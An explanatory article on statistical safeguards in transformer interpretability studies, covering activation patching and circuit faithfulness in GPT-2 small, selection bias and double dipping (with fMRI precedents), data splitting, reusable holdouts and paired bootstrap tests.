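# Separate prompt sets, fixed seeds and paired tests in interpretability experiments

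## What an interpretability experiment measures, and where chance and choice enter

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. A typical study searches the network for the parts that produce some behaviour, removes or alters those parts, and reports how much the behaviour changes. The measured change depends on the network, but also on which prompts the researchers used, which parts they kept after the search, and which random numbers their program drew. Separate prompt sets, random seeds fixed beforehand and paired statistical tests help keep those other influences out of the result, or at least show how large they are.

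Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable token. The model has a stack of layers between input and output, and each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model used in much of this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. Every head adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. A component is any part of a network on which researchers can intervene separately, such as a head, a single neuron or a connection between two parts.

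### One pair of prompts

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small predicts this name. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and paired each with a counterfactual sentence containing three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The counterfactual sentence has the same grammar, but no name repeats, so nothing indicates which name should come next.

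Their main measure was the logit difference, the score of the correct token minus the score of a chosen wrong one:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one ($e^{3.56}$). Subtracting the two scores cancels the effect of any head that raises every name's score equally, leaving only the effects that separate Mary from John. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most for that reason, but warn that the difference can also grow because the wrong name's score fell, which may happen when an intervention simply damages the model. In *Copying Before Suppression*, which studies the same task in models partway through training, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) therefore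 added a stricter measure that also requires the correct name's score to rise relative to that of a third name not in the prompt.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output to remove its contribution. Zero is the obvious replacement for an attention head's output, but later layers may depend on the head's usual output as a constant background. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used the head's average output over partner prompts built from the same template. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name has which role.

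Activation patching is more selective. An activation is the set of numbers that a component outputs on a given run, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the model. The first run, on the Mary-and-John prompt, saves the activations. The second, on the partner prompt, records the output without interference. The third repeats the partner prompt but overwrites one head's activation with the saved one. If the logit difference between Mary and John rises, that head carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda express the rise as a fraction,

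$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{partner}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{original}} - \text{LD}_{\text{partner}}}$$

so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery.

The copying can also go the other way, from the partner run into the original one, which corrupts an activation instead of restoring it. Restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. If two heads can each supply "Mary" without help, restoring either one is enough to recover the behaviour, but corrupting only one has no effect because the other still works. In a real example, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three heads that copy the right name to the output, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads compensated. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a head did not contribute to the behaviour.

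Both methods change the input of every later component. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, confines the change to one route by giving the sending head's replaced activation to a chosen receiver while the other heads receive the original. Researchers can use it to distinguish a head that feeds another directly from one that influences it through a third.

Such work results in a circuit, a set of components and connections that the researchers claim produces the behaviour. They usually test the claim by measuring the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on its own. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this research, uses the common procedure of ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. The circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 heads. With all other heads ablated, the model fell 0.46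 short of its normal 3.56, a faithfulness of 87 percent.

### A study in three steps

In a full study, researchers rank the heads, trace which heads feed into which, and then measure the effect of the resulting set. Each step involves both their decisions and draws from a random number generator, and it helps to distinguish the two.

Ranking begins with a choice of prompts. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines a behaviour as input-output pairs on a specific dataset, so a different dataset is, strictly speaking, a different behaviour. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) gives a small example, in which the task was to copy the last word of a repeated four-word sequence. Huang chose the sequence pattern and the pool of common words, and the generator drew 200 examples from that pool. Using half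 of these examples, Huang ablated each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in turn, recorded the average fall in the log-probability of the correct word, and kept the five heads with the largest falls.

The number five did not come from the data. In their first pass, Dahiya and Blondin kept every head whose replacement improved two measures at once, rather than a preset number of heads. This left 21 of 144 heads in one model, which they then ranked on further prompts. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, enlarged the circuit until it reached 85 percent faithfulness.

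The counterfactual partner matters at least as much as the cut-off. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John" in the two-name sentences, activation patching found at most one of the three name-copying heads. When they changed "Mary" and the first "John" instead, nearly every variant of the method found all three. The choice of metric can also hide heads. GPT-2 small has two heads that push the correct name down, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they scored by probability but found it when they used the logit difference. The correct name's probability was only 0.03 after the corruption, so it could hardly fall further.

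The next step is tracing, which Huang's study omits because it makes no claim about connections. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the direct path from every head to the logits and found the three name-copying heads, along with two that work against them. They then patched the paths from all earlier heads into those three and found four heads that steer those three heads' attention away from "John". Another round found the heads that supply the four with the information that "John" has occurred before. In each round, researchers must decide which receiver to examine, which of its inputs to patch, and how large an effect must be for a head to count, while the generator supplies new sentences and new partner names. Each round also depends on the one before, so a head included by accident becomes a receiver, and researchers then search for the heads that feed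 into it.

The last step, measuring the set, also involves choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, took the finished circuit of Wang and colleagues and varied the test. Cutting connections instead of whole heads raised the score, in one version to a median well over 100 percent. The score also depended on whether the opening clause named the giver or the receiver first, and on the order of averaging and dividing. In an invented example with two prompts, the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25 out of 2.5, or 90 percent. Dividing first gives 75 and 150 percent, which average to 112.5 percent. Both are reasonable readings of "how much of the behaviour the circuit recovers", so readers need to know which one a paper used.

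Removing any five heads might hurt performance, so the effect of removing the top five also needs a baseline. Huang compared the top five with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with another 1,000 random sets that took the same number of heads from each layer as the top five. These controls are deliberately random, and the seed, the number that starts a random generator, determines every draw. The same seed in the same program gives the same prompts and the same control heads. Huang reports seed 0 for the copying prompts, 1 for a set of arithmetic prompts and 42 for the control heads. A rerun reproduced the saved results exactly, apart from the time stamp.

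### Three ways to get a misleading effect

Because the procedure involves so much choice and chance, a large measured effect can have several explanations besides the one the researchers hope for. Three of them need separate treatment, since a remedy for one may not address the others.

Selecting components by their scores can inflate their measured effect. A head's score on a given set of prompts reflects both its lasting influence and chance features of those prompts. Keeping the top five of 144 heads favours heads that scored high partly by chance, and measuring them again on the same prompts repeats the same chance effects. Five heads would still come out on top even if none of the 144 had any influence. Statisticians call this inflation selection bias. To guard against it, researchers can choose components on one group of prompts, the discovery set, and measure the final effect on an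 evaluation set that played no part in any choice. Studies do not always keep the two sets fully separate. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which traces how cues in a prompt sway a model's answer, two of every ten evaluation cases for the Llama model had also been used to select heads.

A result can also depend on a lucky draw of prompts, even when nobody searched for anything. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's score as a random variable that depends on both the prompt and its partner. For connections in GPT-2 small, they found that the exact effect varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. Over 100 independent prompts, the average would have a standard error of about 5 percent of the mean ($0.5/\sqrt{100}$), which is too small to hide a large effect. But near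 the cut-off, a small shift in score can determine whether a component is included in the circuit. Faster approximate methods make this worse because their scores often vary by more than their mean. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how exchanging some examples for others with the same meaning can therefore produce a substantially different circuit.

Researchers can guard against lucky draws by fixing the seeds before they see any results, so that nobody redraws until a good number turns up. They can also use a paired test, which compares two conditions on each prompt and estimates how much the difference might change with other prompts. A fixed seed is still only one draw. *Induction Meets Biology* repeated both discovery and evaluation with five seeds and fresh data each time, which shows directly how much the results vary.

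A ranking can stay nearly the same when the data are redrawn and still depend on the researchers' choices. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) ranked attention heads in a model that processes images and text. The rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads, but redefining the score changed about half the list. A median of 55 heads stayed in common when the type of query changed, and 49 when the researchers changed which tokens' attention went into the score.

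The remaining danger is that a surface feature, such as length or template, varies with the behaviour under study. Such a feature is a confound, meaning something other than the claimed mechanism that could produce the measured difference. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines heads thought to encode social bias. In its data, unfair responses averaged 25.2 tokens and fair ones 49.0. Given one response of each kind, picking the shorter one would identify the unfair response about 83 times in 100, so a head that only tracks length could look like a bias head. Every correlational check in the study was consistent with this explanation, but a further test rejected it, which shows that a confound can fit all the correlations and still be the wrong explanation. New prompts from the same source don't remove the confound, because they have the same difference in length.

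Researchers can address a confound with a comparison that holds the suspected feature constant. They can use partner prompts of equal length and form, or a matched control, which is a comparison set with as many components as the chosen set, usually from the same layers. In Dahiya and Blondin's experiment, the confound came from their own intervention. Replacing a head's output with its output on one other prompt might have helped the model only because that prompt introduced a rival name. They therefore replaced it with an average over many pairs of names in both orders, so that the intervention did not introduce any single name.

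## Choosing and testing on the same data: statistics and brain imaging, 1975 to 2015

A simple example can quantify selection bias. Suppose a researcher ablates each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 100 prompts and records how far the log-probability of the correct token falls, in nats. A fall of 0.1 nats cuts the probability by about 10 percent. Suppose also that no head has any true effect, meaning that ablating it hurts on some prompts and helps on others, but the average over all the prompts the researcher could have drawn is zero. If the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 nat, a head's average over 100 prompts has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ nats.

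A head chosen in advance would score between about −0.2 and 0.2 in 95 of 100 such studies. But the researcher reports the heads that scored highest. The largest of 144 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the five largest average 2.2 above it. The best head therefore scores about 0.26 nats and the top five average about 0.22. The same five heads score 0 on average on new prompts, because their high scores came from prompts that happened to favour them.

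An ordinary significance test does not reveal this problem. If the errors are independent, the average of five heads has a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt{5} = 0.045$, so the average of the top five is 4.8 standard errors above zero. For five heads named beforehand, a result that far from zero would occur by chance about 1.4 times in a million. But the top five were chosen as the best of some 481 million possible sets, so such a result is unremarkable. Using more prompts doesn't fix this. With 400 prompts the top five average only 0.11, but the standard error also halves, so the ratio stays at 4.8. A paired bootstrap, which resamples the prompts, also fails if it draws from the prompts used to rank the heads.

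These figures assume independent errors, but errors are unlikely to be independent when the researcher scores every head on the same prompts. A few prompts on which the model's output is easily disrupted could raise many scores together. An error shared equally by all heads doesn't change their order, so selecting the top heads inflates their scores only through the part of the error that differs between heads. Heads may also fall into groups that respond alike. In the extreme case of 12 groups of 12 identical heads, the top score is the best of 12 draws instead of 144.

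| Errors of the 144 heads | Best head | Top five, average | Standard error of that average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.045 | 4.8 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every two heads | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.077 | 2.0 |
| 12 groups of 12 identical heads | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.6 |

Correlation reduces the inflation, but it also makes the average of five heads less precise because their errors cancel less. A researcher who assumed independence in the middle case would divide 0.15 by 0.045 and report 3.4 standard errors instead of 2.0. Averaging the five effects within each prompt and then computing the standard error across prompts avoids that mistake, but doesn't remove the selection bias.

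### When the true effects outweigh the noise

The example is a worst case, since there was nothing to find. Suppose instead that the heads' true effects $\theta$ differ, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and that each measured score is $y = \theta + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and doesn't depend on $\theta$. The scores then have variance $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$. Their covariance with the true effects is $\tau^2$, because the errors contribute nothing to it. The best linear prediction of a true effect from a score has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of the scores:

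$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid y] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(y - \mu)$$

If effects and errors are both normally distributed, this is exactly the average true effect of heads with score $y$. The fraction, called the shrinkage factor, is the share of a head's lead over the average that should remain on new prompts.

If the standard error stays at 0.1, the mean effect is zero and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, the factor is $0.25/(0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96$. The best of 144 heads would score about 1.34 nats and have a true effect of about 1.29, an inflation of only 4 percent. If the true effects vary only as much as the noise, the factor is 0.5 and half of the best head's score is noise. If there are no true effects, as with the 144 idle heads, the factor is 0.

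The shrinkage formula may fit circuits badly if a few heads matter a lot and most hardly matter. A single factor computed over all the heads then shrinks the scores of the strong heads too much and those of the weak heads too little. Most of the harm from selection bias occurs near the cut-off, where heads with small true effects are hard to tell from heads that scored well by chance.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) found the same pattern in a simulation in *Inference conditional on selection*. They computed an ordinary 90 percent confidence interval for whichever of several candidates had the highest estimate. The interval contained that candidate's true value in fewer than 1 percent of the simulated datasets with no signal, 78 percent with a medium signal and 89 percent with a strong one. A strong signal makes the same candidate win on almost any data, so chance has little effect on the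 choice.

Statisticians have long known of the problem. Neufeld and colleagues quote the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who remarked on it in 1949, and Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community."

### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Neuroscientists had the same problem with far more candidates. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, and a scan typically covers about 100,000 of them. Researchers often first find the voxels that respond to a task, group them into a region of interest, and then analyse that region in detail. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, argued that using the same data for both steps, or "double dipping", distorts the results whenever the final measure isn't independent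 of the selection rule. They showed this on data without the effect the analysis was supposed to detect.

In one example, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers tested whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, revealed which judgement a person was making. They used all the scanning runs to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with more than 90 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers.

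The data were split into odd and even runs only after the voxels had been selected. The voxels were chosen partly because of chance patterns that appeared in both halves, so the test runs had already influenced the classifier. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected the voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75 percent and remained significant. The judgement result had come from double dipping, which had also inflated the object result, and the original results gave no way to tell which effect was real.

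The other example began with a region that really was active. The researchers simulated 18,000 voxels under four conditions, A to D, and made a block of 100 voxels respond equally to A and B but not to C or D. They located the region by comparing A with D, using a threshold strict enough to allow for the thousands of comparisons. They then tested A against B inside the region, where the true difference was zero. The test was significant at the 5 percent level in 20 of 100 simulations. Voxels at the edge of the region were included because noise raised their response to A, and the same noise remained in the later comparison. A strict threshold can establish that an active region exists, but later measurements inside that region can still be biased.

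Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers published in 2008 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience* to find out how common the practice was. They found that 57 papers (42 percent) had at least one analysis that reused the selection data and whose results were not independent of the selection. Another 20 gave too little detail to tell. The affected analysis was not always central to the paper and the distortion may often have been small, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong.

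They recommend first deciding whether selection is needed at all. Researchers can instead report every location and correct for the number of tests. Researchers who do need to single out a region should either show that the final measure is independent of the selection rule or use independent data for the final analysis.

Independence is hard to demonstrate because selection and testing can share noise even when they use different quantities. For example, selecting voxels by their total response to A and B can bias a test of the difference between A and B. If there are more measurements of A than of B, the estimate for B is noisier. Voxels with a high total then tend to be those in which noise raised B, so the estimate of A minus B is too low. A circuit study that ranks heads by one metric and reports another on the same prompts may have the same problem, because the same noise may affect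 both metrics.

### Puzzlingly high correlations

A dispute in the same year concerned studies that linked brain activity to personality and emotion. Some reported correlations of .88 or even .96 between a questionnaire score and the response of a brain region. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, thought such numbers too high to be true because noisy measurements limit how strongly two quantities can correlate:

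$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects real differences, the same ratio as the shrinkage factor. Vul and colleagues put reliability at no more than about .8 for personality questionnaires and about .7 for fMRI measures. With those reliabilities, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce an observed correlation of about .75 (they give .74).

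They asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had computed their correlations, and received details for 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had used the same data to correlate every voxel with the behavioural score, select those above a threshold, and report the correlation in the selected voxels. Most of the very high correlations came from this group.

Vul and colleagues tested the method on noise by simulating 1,000 experiments, each with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels of random numbers. They kept the voxels that correlated positively with a random behavioural score at $p < .01$. With 10 subjects, only correlations above about .7 can pass that threshold. Dozens of voxels pass by chance, so the method reports a high correlation whether or not a real one exists. It also produces a tidy scatterplot, which readers may take as a sign that the result doesn't depend on a few outliers.

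Selection can also create a false difference between groups. In one study that Vul and colleagues discuss, activity in the insula, a brain region, correlated with jealousy at .88 in men and −.03 in women. The researchers had chosen the location because of its correlation in men, so only the men's figure was biased upward. Researchers studying a circuit would repeat this mistake if they compared their top heads with randomly chosen heads on the same prompts they used to rank them.

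The article drew several replies in the same journal. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager objected that the studies did not select voxels and then test them again. In their view, a search of the whole brain is a single valid test, and the correlation reported afterwards only describes what the search found. They also disputed the ceiling and used the survey of Vul and colleagues to estimate the average inflation at about .12. Nichols and Poline (2009) called the argument overstated and said that neuroimaging researchers already knew its main points. The statistician Nicole Lazar, in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations”* (2009), pointed out that the problem was selection bias, which is neither new nor specific to brain scans.

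Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. With 20 subjects, a correlation must exceed .68 to reach $p < .001$, so every correlation that passes looks large. With 100 subjects, it need only exceed .32. In the shrinkage formula, the problem Yarkoni described is too large a noise variance, which larger samples reduce. An independent sample would also have exposed the inflation in the small studies.

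Lieberman and colleagues are right that a properly corrected search can establish that a correlation exists. It does not establish the correlation's size, though readers commonly take a published correlation as a measure of size. In their *Reply to comments* (2009), Vul and colleagues distinguished inflated correlations from a more serious error in correcting for multiple tests, which can produce a finding where there is no effect. According to Discover's *The Voodoo Strikes Back*, they knew of only two papers with that error.

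### Splitting the data and what it costs

Vul and colleagues recommended either choosing regions without looking at the behavioural data or selecting voxels on half of the scanning runs and measuring the correlation on the other half. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, trace such data splitting back to at least a 1975 paper by Cox. If the two parts are independent, a hypothesis chosen on the first can be treated as fixed in advance when it is tested on the second. An ordinary test on the second part then has its stated error rate, however the researcher searched the first. The researcher does not have to write down the search rule or correct for the number of hypotheses tried on the first part.

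The data used for choosing and the data used for testing must actually be independent. Measurements taken close together in time tend to resemble each other, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues advise fMRI researchers to split their data by whole runs instead of by individual time points. Prompts that differ only in a name could pose a similar problem if they are divided between the two sets.

Splitting also leaves less data for both steps. If one of the 144 heads in the earlier example had a true effect of 0.3 nats and the others had none, ranking the heads on all 100 prompts together would put it in the top five about 87 percent of the time. If the researcher had named that head in advance, a test at the 5 percent level on all 100 prompts would detect its effect 85 percent of the time. With 50 prompts for each step, the standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.14. The head then makes the top five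 61 percent of the time, and a test on the other 50 prompts detects its effect 56 percent of the time. Both steps succeed in only 34 percent of studies, compared with 74 percent when each step has its own 100 prompts. Researchers who generate prompts from templates can therefore recover the lost power with more computing time, an option that a brain-imaging laboratory with 20 volunteers does not have.

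Kriegeskorte and colleagues regard the selection data as what a researcher gives up in exchange for a specific hypothesis. Without a search, the researcher could test only a vaguer claim, such as that some head matters, and that might need even more data. Still, splitting wastes information, because the search may need only a little of what the selection prompts contain and the final test doesn't use them at all. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) proves that data splitting is in general "inadmissible" for controlling the chance of any false positive, meaning that some other method does at least as well in every situation and better in some. The split is also arbitrary, and a researcher who used a different random split might select different heads.

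Cross-validation recovers some of the loss. The researcher divides the 100 prompts into ten parts of 10, selects heads on nine parts, tests them on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served once as the test. Each selection uses 90 prompts, and all 100 contribute to the final estimate. The researcher must repeat the whole selection in every round, because choosing the heads once on all the data would repeat the error of the brain classifier. The selected heads may also differ between rounds, in which case the result describes how well the selection procedure works on average, which isn't quite the same as the effect of the five heads named in a paper.

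### Correcting for the selection

A researcher can also use all the data for both steps and adjust the test for how the hypothesis came to be chosen. Fithian and colleagues illustrate this with scientists who test only effects that look large. Each estimate has a standard error of 1, and the scientists ignore any that lie within 1 of zero. Among true effects of zero that they do test, the usual cut-off of 1.96 gives a false positive 16 percent of the time instead of 5:

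$$\frac{P(|Y| > 1.96)}{P(|Y| > 1)} \approx \frac{0.05}{0.32} \approx 0.16$$

Raising the cut-off to 2.41 restores 5 percent. The general rule is to control the probability of a false rejection given that the researcher selected the hypothesis,

$$P(\text{reject } H_0 \mid H_0 \text{ selected}) \le \alpha$$

where $H_0$ is the hypothesis of no effect and $\alpha$ the permitted error rate.

For the winner of a ranking, this means comparing its score only with scores high enough to win. Suppose that the best of the 144 heads scores 0.26 and the runner-up 0.23, each with a standard error of 0.1 and independent errors. For a head with no effect, the probability of exceeding 0.26, given that it exceeded 0.23, is $0.0047/0.0107 = 0.43$. The winner's score is therefore no evidence of an effect, although an uncorrected one-sided test would give $p = 0.005$. The correction weakens the evidence much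 less when the winner leads by a wide margin. If the winner had scored 0.50, the corrected probability would be about 3 in 100,000.

A simpler approach is to widen every confidence interval to allow for the number of candidates, as the Bonferroni correction does. Neufeld and colleagues tested this with one candidate whose true value was 4 and others whose true value was 0. The widened 90 percent intervals contained the winner's true value in 98 percent of all datasets, but in only 81 percent of those where a wrong candidate won. Because of this shortfall, Neufeld and colleagues prefer methods that condition on which candidate was chosen.

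Conditioning requires a selection rule that the researcher can state mathematically, and often a separate derivation for each rule. This makes it poorly suited to a circuit that someone assembled over several rounds of looking at plots. The confidence intervals can also be very wide when the selected option only narrowly beat the others, and in some settings their average width is infinite. Fithian and colleagues proposed data carving as a compromise, in which the researcher selects on one part of the data, then tests on all of it, conditional on the selection. This is more powerful than splitting, but Neufeld and colleagues note that software for it isn't readily available.

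### Why a held-out set wears out

Splitting the data protects a result only as long as the held-out part influences no decision. If a researcher tests a circuit on the evaluation prompts, finds the effect disappointing, changes the cut-off and tests again, the evaluation set has become a second discovery set. Suppose someone tries 20 circuits with the same true effect, each measured with an independent error of 0.1 nats. On average, the best will appear about 0.19 nats better than it is.

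Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing held-out data can inflate a classifier's score. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent. Their simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets. From these, the analyst took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63 percent on both the training set and the held-out set, but only 50 percent on fresh data. The seemingly prudent step of using the held-out data to screen all 10,000 attributes had fitted the classifier to that data.

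The damage depends on how much the answers reveal. Suppose a held-out set has probability $\beta$ of misleading the analyst about any analysis fixed beforehand. After $k$ yes-or-no answers, there are up to $2^k$ possible next analyses, one for each sequence of answers. The probability that the set misleads about the chosen analysis can therefore be as high as $2^k\beta$. Ten answers can multiply the risk by 1,024. If at most one of the ten is a failure, however, only 11 sequences are possible, and the factor drops to 11. A held-out set can therefore be reused more times if it mostly confirms what the training data already suggested.

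Dwork and colleagues built their reusable holdout on this idea. The analyst works freely with the training data but can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each question, the algorithm compares the average in the training set with the average in the held-out set. If the two agree within a slightly randomised threshold, the analyst learns only that the training result holds up. If they disagree, the algorithm returns the held-out average with some random noise added and counts one failure. After a set number of failures, it stops answering. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, but its answers could be off by up to 0.04. When the researchers gave 20 attributes a real but weak relation to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

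The guarantee allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of failures grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. For a small experiment, these growth rates can sound more generous than they are. For measures between 0 and 1, answering 20 questions with an accuracy of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence takes about $\ln(20/0.05)/0.1^2 \approx 600$ held-out examples, before any constant factor or allowance for failures. Even Dwork and colleagues used a looser setting in their own experiment than their proof requires. The method in *The Generic Holdout* (2018) can test a wider class of hypotheses, but releases only a yes or no for each. Before such methods, according to Dwork and colleagues, the only known safe course was to collect a new held-out set whenever an analysis depended on earlier validation results. Collecting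 a new set is still simpler for researchers who can generate another hundred prompts in seconds.

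## Comparing two conditions on the same prompts: paired tests from 1979 to today

Researchers who haven't used their evaluation prompts to make any choices still need to know how much of a result on those prompts could be due to chance. The result is usually a difference between two conditions, such as the intact model and the model with five heads ablated, or five chosen heads and five control heads. If both conditions use the same prompts, a paired test can often detect much smaller differences than a test that treats the two sets of scores as unrelated.

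### Why pairing helps

Prompts differ in difficulty. A sentence with unfamiliar names may score low whichever heads the researcher ablates, and an easy sentence may score high. An unpaired test counts this variation as noise in both conditions, although most of it cancels in the difference between each prompt's two scores.

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the scores on prompt $i$ under the two conditions. Over $n$ independent prompts, the difference between the two averages has variance

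$$\text{Var}(\bar a - \bar b) = \frac{\text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(b) - 2\,\text{Cov}(a,b)}{n}$$

If the conditions use separate prompts, the covariance between their scores is zero. If they use the same prompts and the scores rise and fall together, the variance of the difference between a prompt's two scores is smaller by twice the covariance.

Take 200 prompts whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 nat in each condition and a correlation of 0.8 between conditions. The standard error is

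$$\sqrt{\frac{1+1}{200}} = 0.10 \;\text{ unpaired,} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{1+1-1.6}{200}} = 0.045 \;\text{ paired.}$$

Without pairing, a difference of 0.15 nats is then 1.5 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 13 times in 100. With pairing, it is 3.4 standard errors from zero, which chance would produce less than once in 1,000 times. When the two conditions have equal standard deviations, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by one minus the correlation between their scores. An unpaired test would therefore need 1,000 prompts per condition to be as precise as the paired test with 200.

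Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired formula for comparing two language models on the same test questions. Models tend to score low on the same questions, so their scores usually correlate, and pairing then makes the comparison more precise without extra questions. One of the paper's worked examples understates this gain. For two models with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, Miller says the variance falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula gives a fall of half, from 1/6 to 1/12. Detecting a true difference of 0.03 in 80 percent of experiments would therefore take about 727 questions, not the 969 in the paper.

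Pairing changes the standard error but not the estimated difference, which is 0.15 either way. If one condition tends to score high on the prompts where the other scores low, the covariance is negative and the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one. The researcher should still report the paired standard error, because it is the correct one for conditions that share prompts.

### The paired bootstrap

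The formula works for averages, but faithfulness is often a ratio of two averages, and some studies report medians or rank correlations. In *Bootstrap Methods*, Efron (1979) proposed a general method: treat the observed sample as a stand-in for the population, draw new samples from it, and measure how much the statistic varies between them. One of his examples was the median, for which an older method that leaves out one observation at a time is unreliable.

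For two conditions on the same prompts, the procedure is:

1. Subtract one condition's score from the other's on each of the $n$ prompts, giving the differences $d_i = a_i - b_i$.
2. Set the seed of the random generator.
3. Draw $n$ prompts from the $n$ available, with replacement, so that some prompts occur several times and others not at all.
4. Average the differences of the prompts in this draw.
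5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are $B$ averages, for example 5,000.
6. Sort the averages and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95 percent interval.

Suppose four prompts give differences of 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.2. One draw might contain the third prompt twice and the first and second once each, for an average of 0.3. Another might contain the fourth prompt twice and the first and second once each, for an average of 0.1. The spread of thousands of such averages estimates how much the result would vary with other prompts.

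In the example with 200 prompts, the interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.24. Drawing prompts separately for each condition would break the pairs and widen the interval to about −0.05 to 0.35. For a ratio such as faithfulness, the researcher draws each prompt's circuit and full-model logit differences together and recomputes the whole ratio for each resample.

Percentile intervals are too narrow when there are few prompts. If the differences are normally distributed, the interval is about 18 percent narrower than one from the usual t-test with 10 prompts, and about 1 percent narrower with 200.

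Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, used the paired bootstrap to compare translation systems. BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, pools counts of matching word sequences over the whole test set, so it is not an average of sentence scores and has no simple standard error. Koehn drew sentences from the test set with replacement, scored both systems on the same draw, and counted how often one beat the other. If a system won in at least 95 percent of the draws, Koehn concluded with 95 percent confidence that it was better.

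Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, used the paired bootstrap on a range of language tasks. They found that the gain in score needed for significance depended partly on how similar the two systems were. Similar systems tend to make the same errors, so their scores covary more and a smaller gain is enough.

Miller addresses the same kind of comparison but does not continue this line of work, instead computing the paired standard error directly. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated. For an average over 200 independent prompts, the two methods give almost the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for ratios like faithfulness and measures like BLEU.

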